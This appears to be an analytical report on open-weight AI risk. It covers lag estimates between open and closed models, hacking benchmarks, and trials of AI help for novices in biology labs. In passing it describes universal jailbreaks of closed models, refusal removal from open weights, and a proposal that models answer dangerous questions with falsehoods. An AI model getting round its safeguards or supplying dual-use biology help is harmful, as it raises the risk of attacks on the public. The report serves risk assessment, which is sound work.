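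Chinese developers usually publish no safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies, including Z.ai, released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by the day of release. The review counts minor variants and flagships equally, so it probably understates how often the companies report on their most capable models. For GLM-5.2, though, outsiders supplied nearly all the evidence.

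### The most capable model and the riskiest

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded from the results that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." He meant that a model's safeguards matter as much as its ability, so a slightly weaker model that helps anyone may be more dangerous than the strongest model with good safeguards.

Suppose a closed model can complete 40 of 100 harmful tasks but refuses 95 of them, while an open model can complete 20 and refuses none. If the closed model is equally likely to refuse tasks it can and can't complete, an ordinary user gets two completed tasks from it and 20 from the open model. The closed model would give that user more help only if it refused fewer than half the tasks. The refusal rates are invented, but the completion rates are close to the scores of GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial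 progress.

The hacking results fit Papadatos's point well for an ordinary user. With its server-side safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2, but the public versions of such models have those safeguards on. Opus 4.7 blocked SaferAI from finishing its test, while GLM-5.2 worked through all of it.

The ability gap looks smaller in biology, so safeguards matter more to the ranking. If two models have nearly the same knowledge, the one that answers more questions will help an attacker more. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only months behind in biology, and CAISI found that it answered sensitive questions more readily than the American models. But the calculation needs a count of tasks completed correctly, and CAISI did not check the biology answers for accuracy. Papadatos's point is therefore a reasonable inference in biology, but less measurement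 supports it there than in hacking.

It also holds only for tasks that the weaker model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* included a set of long attack scenarios, and GLM-5.2 completed none of them. It often got through the early stages but failed to complete the remaining steps. If an attack needs every step to succeed, 20 partial successes may achieve nothing, and the model's willingness to help makes no difference. If only the strongest closed models can complete such an attack, they are the greater risk whenever their safeguards fail. The same could be true of a long biological project in which one uncorrected mistake ruins the work, although a person might get past some failures that would stop an agent working alone.

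Closed models' safeguards do fail. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. In the calculation above, the closed model would complete all 40 tasks for a user with a reliable jailbreak, twice as many as the open one. The developer can then fix the closed model, so this advantage may not last, but a skilled attacker who needs a model only briefly may still prefer the jailbroken one.

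When people use models as their developers offer them, an open-weight model from one company may have stronger safeguards than a closed model from another. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades developers on tests of weapons-related requests, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Z.ai scored 59.3, below Anthropic's 73.5 and OpenAI's 67.5 but above Google's 50.9 and DeepSeek's 31.6. These company-wide scores combine four kinds of risk, so they don't measure GLM-5.2's safeguards in biology, but they are consistent with CAISI's finding that Z.ai's model was more cautious than its Chinese competitors.

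That order changes once people alter the weights. Z.ai's greater caution does not hinder an attacker who removes GLM-5.2's refusals, and such an attacker would choose between that model and DeepSeek's on ability alone. The most capable open-weight model is therefore likely to be the riskiest in the hands of anyone who can modify it or download a modified copy. Papadatos's distinction matters most when comparing open models with closed ones, and he concluded from it that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

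## How many months open models trail closed ones

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. Estimates vary widely even for a single model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI judged it comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The UK's AISI matched it to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short hacking tasks, and to Claude Opus 4.5, then nearly seven months old, on long ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index that combines several difficult benchmarks and matched it to GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

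### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it plotted the best open and best closed scores over time and measured how long open models took to match closed ones. Since January 2023, open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126.

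The gap has varied widely around this average. In 2024 it fell to zero when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading closed model, and it reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate of four months, using a different calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took that day's best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these samples. Under a stricter rule requiring the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

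The gap looks larger when measured by score. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The measured lag also depends on which closed model's release it is counted from. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is almost eight and a half months counting from GPT-5, which Kimi had overtaken, and five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above Kimi. Epoch AI's 2026 calculation uses the second method. CAISI and UK AISI usually give the age of the closed model that an open one matches, which produces longer lags from the same scores.

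### CAISI's single ability level

CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, then estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

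CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

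V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The trend lines that CAISI fitted to the leading Chinese and American models were also roughly eight months apart.

The eight-month figure is based on a single ability level, which averages over large differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but it was 16 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, and 17 behind on a test of abstract reasoning.

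CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking reported scores for each test but did not give a lag in months. It included the DeepSeek models that CAISI had evaluated in September 2025. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model still trailed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic hacking and software tasks.

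### Lags in hacking

For its July 2026 comparison, UK AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks. It chose the tasks from a larger set so that it could compare the results with earlier ones. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, which ranged from technically trained beginner to expert. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

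The longest published test was a 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore exceed seven months, although UK AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months. UK AISI gave the network tests less weight because it had fewer of them and could not tell whether models stopped for lack of hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

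Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time, based on how long each task would take a human expert. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The task length that models could manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could, or about an hour and a half when the best closed models managed three hours. The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. At the slower rate since 2019, one doubling every 9.8 months, a 5.7-month lag would have left open models at two-thirds of the closed models' task length.

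In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on a hacking version of its index (listed in *Open-weight models*).

On 9 November *Wired* reported a study by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals had models break into simulated company networks in two scenarios. In the harder one, they had to use one company's network to reach a second company's. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21.

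The two percentages are averages over the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If the scenarios had equal weight, DeepSeek must have led slightly in the easier one, by about 78 percent to 75. Vals's researcher Nikhil Ravi concluded that open models were starting to catch up with the restricted ones. But converting an eight-point difference into months would require results from older closed models on the same networks.

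### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates. Two come from *How far behind are open models?*, which analysed about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Source | Domain | Models | Lag | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best open and closed models since January 2023 | 3.5 months | Varied; briefly zero in 2024 |
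| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months; 6 by a stricter rule | Slightly wider |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months | Roughly steady |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | Shorter than for V4 Pro |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Open and closed models | 4–6 months | Smallest around January 2025 |
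| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Open and closed models | 8–10 months | Smallest around January 2025 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4–7 months | Narrower; 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Open and closed models | 5.7 months | Not given |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6–7 months | Not given |
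| Vals, November 2026 | Hacking | A DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | No figure in months; 73% against 81% | Narrower, according to Vals |

The gap was wider before 2025. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite score in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025, around the time the gap was smallest.

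The evidence that the gap has kept narrowing since then is much weaker. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by half a month, which is well within the uncertainty of the first figure and may be due to the new calculation. CAISI's 2026 estimates fell from eight months to six, but they describe two models released within two months of each other, and one good release could explain the difference.

The evidence that the gap is narrowing is strongest for hacking, and it comes mostly from UK AISI. AISI's 2025 figures come from internal evaluations, so outsiders cannot check them in detail. Its 2026 figures measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. If no open model had improved on GLM-5.2 for three months after its release, a four-month lag would have grown to seven. Epoch AI's daily average includes these increases between releases.

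Lag estimates also respond slowly when closed models advance suddenly. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Nobody can measure how far open models trail on this task until one of them completes it.

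### Why the answers differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether the tests are public or private. Public questions can leak into a model's training data, and a developer can also train heavily on similar ones. V4 Pro looked about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worse.

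Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on benchmarks but generalise less well to long, unfamiliar work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but UK AISI's results fit his view, since GLM-5.2 lagged further on the simulated networks than on short tasks. But private tests can overstate the gap, because researchers who protect their questions by sending them to an outside hosting company may get a poorly configured copy of an open model.

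Closed models don't always do better on new questions. The Israeli security company A Security generated web applications with hidden flaws for its test, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and included the older GPT-5.6 Sol but no model from Anthropic. Leaving out some of the strongest closed models can make the lag disappear. A Security's software also divided the work among four agents and gave them leads to follow, which reduces the need for long-term planning.

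A change in scoring alone can reverse the ranking of open and closed models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-scored a security benchmark that includes writing rules to detect attacks. On one stage, the median open model led the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the original scoring but trailed by 0.63 to 0.70 under the new metrics.

Researchers also have to decide how much computing each model may use. In Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3 Codex managed three-hour hacking tasks with two million tokens and ten-hour tasks with ten million. In the Vals study, an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 and one with OpenAI's model cost $17 to $46. For the price of one attempt with OpenAI's model, an attacker could make at least five with DeepSeek, so comparing the models at equal cost would probably show a shorter lag than comparing them at equal numbers of attempts.

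Distillation, training one model on another's answers, can shorten the lag by letting a developer copy skills from another company's model. It works best for abilities that appear in ordinary answers and for models that anyone can query. Developers cannot readily distil a competitor's private model, so the lag behind such models may be longer. It is uncertain how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model, and the suggestion that Z.ai used it for GLM-5.2 is unconfirmed.

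CAISI's trend lines compare Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch AI compares all open models with closed ones. In mid-2024 the best open model was Meta's Llama, so the open-weight gap could be zero while Chinese developers were still behind. The leading open models of 2026 are Chinese, so the two comparisons are now more alike. They still differ when a Chinese company keeps a strong model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, or an American company publishes weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

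### When an open equivalent of Claude Opus 4 was due

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Adding each lag to that date gives the expected date of an open-weight model of the same ability.

| Lag used | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025: 3.5 months | Early September 2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026: 4 months | 22 September 2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026, stricter rule: 6 months | 22 November 2025 |
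| Lyptus Research, hacking: 5.7 months | Mid-November 2025 |
| UK AISI, hacking in 2026: 4–7 months | 22 September to 22 December 2025 |
| UK AISI, hacking in 2025: 6–10 months | 22 November 2025 to 22 March 2026 |
| CAISI: 8 months | 22 January 2026 |
| Private benchmarks: 8–10 months | 22 January to 22 March 2026 |

On Epoch AI's index, an open equivalent to Opus 4 arrived sooner than any of these dates. DeepSeek released R1-0528 six days after Opus 4, and in the index's May 2026 edition it scored 142.2 to Opus 4's 143.4, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Two months after Opus 4, on 25 July, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking surpassed it with 145.8. The average lags overestimated the wait because they measure the distance to the leading closed model, and on this index Opus 4 trailed OpenAI's o3, which came out a month earlier and scored 147.3.

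CAISI's tests give a different answer for each kind of work. The table shows scores in percent from its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 78.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 66.7 | 73.3 | 84.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
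| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 36.0 | 50.5 |

An open model was ahead of Opus 4 in science questions and mathematics within a week of Opus 4's release. Kimi K2 Thinking was still more than ten points behind it in software and hacking after five and a half months. By April 2026, eleven months after Opus 4 came out, CAISI considered V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5. GPT-5 had beaten Opus 4 on five of the eight tests in the Kimi evaluation and was within four points of it on the other three. An open-weight model had therefore very probably reached Opus 4's general level by spring 2026, but this does not establish when one reached its level in biology.

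### Whether these lags apply to biology

UK AISI warned that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other abilities. The lag may be longer in biology. The newsletter Interconnects predicted that coding would be the one domain where open models stay close, because developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. Laboratory work offers much less public data, since scientists rarely publish their failed experiments, and it is much harder to check automatically, since testing a proposed fix may take weeks at the bench. Distillation should also transfer less biology than programming, because Anthropic and OpenAI have used classifiers since 2025 to block many of the most sensitive biology answers.

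Tests of scientific knowledge, where open models have done best, suggest a shorter lag. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on FrontierScience, two points above Opus 4.6, which was about two months older. Open models have done worst when they had to work alone through many steps. A person in a laboratory can do some of that work by keeping track of the plan and noticing when a step has failed. For someone who mainly needs answers to technical questions, the lag in science knowledge may be more relevant than the lag in autonomous hacking, though it is only a rough guide to practical troubleshooting.

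The published biology results suggest a rough lag of four months. OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI released gpt-oss just under four months after o3. The specially trained version trailed o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, so the lag was longer on those. The lag might also have been longer for Chinese models from summer 2025, since DeepSeek R1-0528 scored slightly lower than the specially trained gpt-oss, though it hadn't had the same training.

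SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that included dual-use biology. This is the most direct estimate for a Chinese model, but it covers one open model at one time, so it can't show whether the lag in biology is growing or shrinking. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same biology tests to open and closed models from successive months, with refusals removed from all of them. The text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test would be a reasonable choice, since the best models still have room to improve on it.

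## Whether the models help novices in a laboratory

If an open-weight model matches Claude Opus 4 in biology, anyone who downloads it gets roughly the help that Opus 4 could give, without Anthropic's classifiers. Test scores don't show how much that help improves a beginner's laboratory work. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in which participants could use Opus 4 itself, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It found no significant difference between people with AI models and people with the internet alone in how many completed the main series of tasks.

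### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial ran from late June to late August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, the research organisation behind the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

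Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave each participant a goal but no instructions, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

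At the start, participants could choose between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, several versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the final weeks. All of these models are closed, and the researchers blocked models from every other company, so nobody used DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi. But the closed models ran without safety classifiers, as a downloaded open model would.

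| Result | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical single task, estimated afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, all but DNA assembly. Its lead in cell culture was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among the 128 who attended regularly. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater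 chance of a false positive.

The difference in partial progress was in the same direction. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people completed the step in the group with models. The models apparently helped people start the tasks and get further, but few people in either group finished them.

### What a null result of this size can exclude

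Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead of the internet-only group, at 7.8 percent to 6.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with models. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent for the same two groups.

With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion from the internet group's 6.6 percent to about 12.3 percent. For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73 percent.

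The interval in the table ranges from models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of its level without them, to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected models to multiply it by about 2.1, so their result does not exclude the effect they set out to find. By the standard they used to plan the trial, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 percent would take roughly 440 people in each group.

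The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. If 30 of 100 novices succeeded with the internet alone, about 43 would succeed with AI help. They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5 percent. This result suggests a modest benefit but doesn't demonstrate one, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

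The trial is more informative about very large effects, and an uplift above 2.6 times on a typical task looks unlikely for these models and users. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The models of mid-2025 probably fell well short of a fivefold uplift. But the trial's interval includes 2.53, the uplift that Anthropic measured for Opus 4 when people only had to write a plan. The trial and Anthropic's test measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, and the trial doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution was unnecessary.

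A real attempt would be harder than the study in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or link the tasks into one project. But they could work only during the sessions, and a determined person could take longer than eight weeks.

Governments and AI companies could afford a larger trial. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. For comparison, METR put the cost of two well-known biology question sets at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Time is the bigger obstacle, because the trial took four people more than a year and the leading models changed before the results came out.

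### Wrong advice in the transcripts

The participants' conversations with the models give a better idea of why so few succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, analysed these conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a decision in the DNA-assembly task that can be made with only a computer.

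In the original records, 60 of the 77 people with access to models had requested materials, and 56 of those had requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task. This looked like strong evidence that a lack of laboratory skill was the problem, since the other 44 had apparently requested the right materials and then failed at the bench.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. The 12 successes were 41 percent of the 29 people who could have succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

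The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so 41 percent is probably too high a success rate to expect from everyone else. If that rate did apply to the 31 who chose wrongly, correct advice would have produced about 13 more successes and roughly doubled the total. These figures cover only the group with models, so they cannot give a new estimate of uplift over the internet. They do show that the low success rate was partly a failure of advice, which better models could correct without any improvement in manual skill.

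Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness. The model group requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were correct about equally often. A novice often can't tell that an answer is wrong or work out what to ask next. Over the eight weeks, the model group grew less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

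Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in their study, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, because the mistakes they describe came at a step where a model can do most of the work itself. But the improvement they report is in the quality of advice, and some people who received better advice would still fail at the laboratory work.

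Results about language models tend to age quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models and judged that 44 percent had expired and another 34 percent had weakened. Most of the expired findings concerned things that earlier models could not do. This does not establish that the laboratory result has expired, but findings like "mid-2025 models gave little help" often do not hold for newer models.

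Developers also report progress on laboratory work, though not from trials with novices. The Hindustan Times quoted Anthropic as stating in August 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Such data are often ambiguous or come from failed experiments, so the tasks are closer than textbook questions to the help a struggling beginner would need.

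Open-weight models have probably also gained some of this ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is newer than every model in the trial. Researchers with access to the transcripts could put the participants' original questions to open models and count the wrong answers, which would cost far less than a new trial. GLM-5.2 cannot read images, but this may not matter much, because although 60 percent of participants with access to models uploaded images, those who uploaded more did no better at cell culture.

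### Novices working at a computer

In a second study from February 2026, novices gained much more from AI models, but they did no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Some participants had language models and others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

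Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They outscored human experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores for comparison. Scale AI reported the largest differences on longer and more complex tasks.

The study's abstract refers to several models without naming them. The headline figure pools their results, so it isn't an estimate of how much an open-weight model would help novices. 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information, so any safeguards the models had did little to hinder them.

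The scores behind the ratio were low even with models. The newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy was about 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them. These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, which is lower than 4.16 but within its interval. The article also criticises the study because the only task that directly tested dual-use ability had the noisiest results. The problems were very hard, so novices with models could have a low average and still beat experts on some of the sets, but such accuracy would be a poor basis for a long project in which every stage has to work.

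The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the participants must have ignored good answers, asked poor questions or changed correct answers to wrong ones. In the laboratory trial, too, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. A model's test score can therefore overstate how much it will help a beginner, though the gap should shrink if newer models handle poor questions better.

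In the trial, the models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, which is hands-on work, and they did worst on DNA assembly, where much depended on a choice made at a computer. The trial therefore only partly supports the idea that the two studies differ because models help with knowledge and not with physical work. A simpler distinction, suggested by the transcripts, is that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, whereas the models often gave wrong answers about the DNA.

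Scale AI suggested that models could answer high-risk questions with plausible falsehoods, because users easily recognise a refusal and find a way around it. The laboratory trial is some evidence that this might work on novices, since the models often gave wrong advice and 27 people used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt. But false answers would also mislead legitimate researchers whose questions looked suspicious. They would give little protection in an open-weight model, because a user could check them against another model's answers or train the model to stop giving them.

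### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biologists and security researchers disagree about how long the need for tacit knowledge will hold novices back. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI defends the traditional view. She argues that finding instructions was never the hard part, since those for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades. People learn laboratory work as apprentices, by failing repeatedly next to someone who can see what went wrong. A novice working alone may ruin a sample and not find out for weeks, or never learn why.

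Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors and microbiologists. In 1993 it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo and harmed nobody. Money and general scientific training evidently did not make up for a lack of experience with the particular work. The case is less conclusive about AI, because the cult had no language model to ask and several of its errors were misjudgements that a knowledgeable adviser could have explained in words.

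Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued the opposite at RAND in 2025. According to the summary of their paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they want researchers to stop presuming that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They divide it into separate abilities and argue that a model can put guidance on each into words. Their example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but used online sources to teach himself to build a bomb. They consider his work more complex than the cell and DNA techniques used with animal viruses.

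Breivik's success shows that persistence can replace training in at least one demanding technical project. But he worked with chemicals, which do not die or become contaminated as living cultures do, and a single success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. He also did it without AI. If a determined person can learn such work from the internet, the danger is greater than Olvera believes, but a model may add less to it.

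SecureBio's scientists take a position between the two. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues wrote that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They think learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, and they accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier. They worry that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

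Jia and colleagues cite the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year as evidence that beginners can acquire those skills. Those students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so they are a poor comparison for someone working in secret. The trial is a better comparison because its participants had no human guidance. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive and growing within eight weeks, although the researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

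That result is evidence against the idea that hands-on skill in general is a lasting barrier. But the rest of the trial suggests that it still matters, since about 94 percent of participants did not complete the core sequence even with materials and equipment provided. Wrong advice explains some of those failures, but more than half of the people who had made the right choices about DNA still failed at the bench.

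The remaining disagreement is mostly about troubleshooting. If a model can explain an unexpected result, a novice no longer needs the years of experience that Jia and colleagues describe. But if the cause is something the novice did without noticing, the model won't have the information it needs. Olvera thinks that automated laboratories and live video feedback could eventually solve this problem, but experts must set up existing systems for each new process.

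People with some laboratory training complicate the dispute because they already have the basic skills in question. An open-weight model that gave good troubleshooting advice would supply the main thing they lack. The laboratory trial and Zhang's study both recruited novices, so neither measured how much people with some training gain.

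## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: two releases with known hacking skills

Hacking skill is much quicker to test than biological uplift because software can automatically check whether an attack on a practice system worked. As a result, evidence about two Chinese models' hacking skills was public before their weights were released in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published their results between those dates, and Moonshot went ahead with the release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model's hacking skill had grown faster than the company expected.

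### What government testers found in Kimi K3

The government results appeared on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The last stage, full code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

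Kimi K3 did not reach full code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable US models did so on an average of 20. Partial successes gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading US models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had measured 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 in its own assessment, so differences of a few points on this test mean little, but Kimi K3's 44-point gap to the leading US models is far too large to dismiss.

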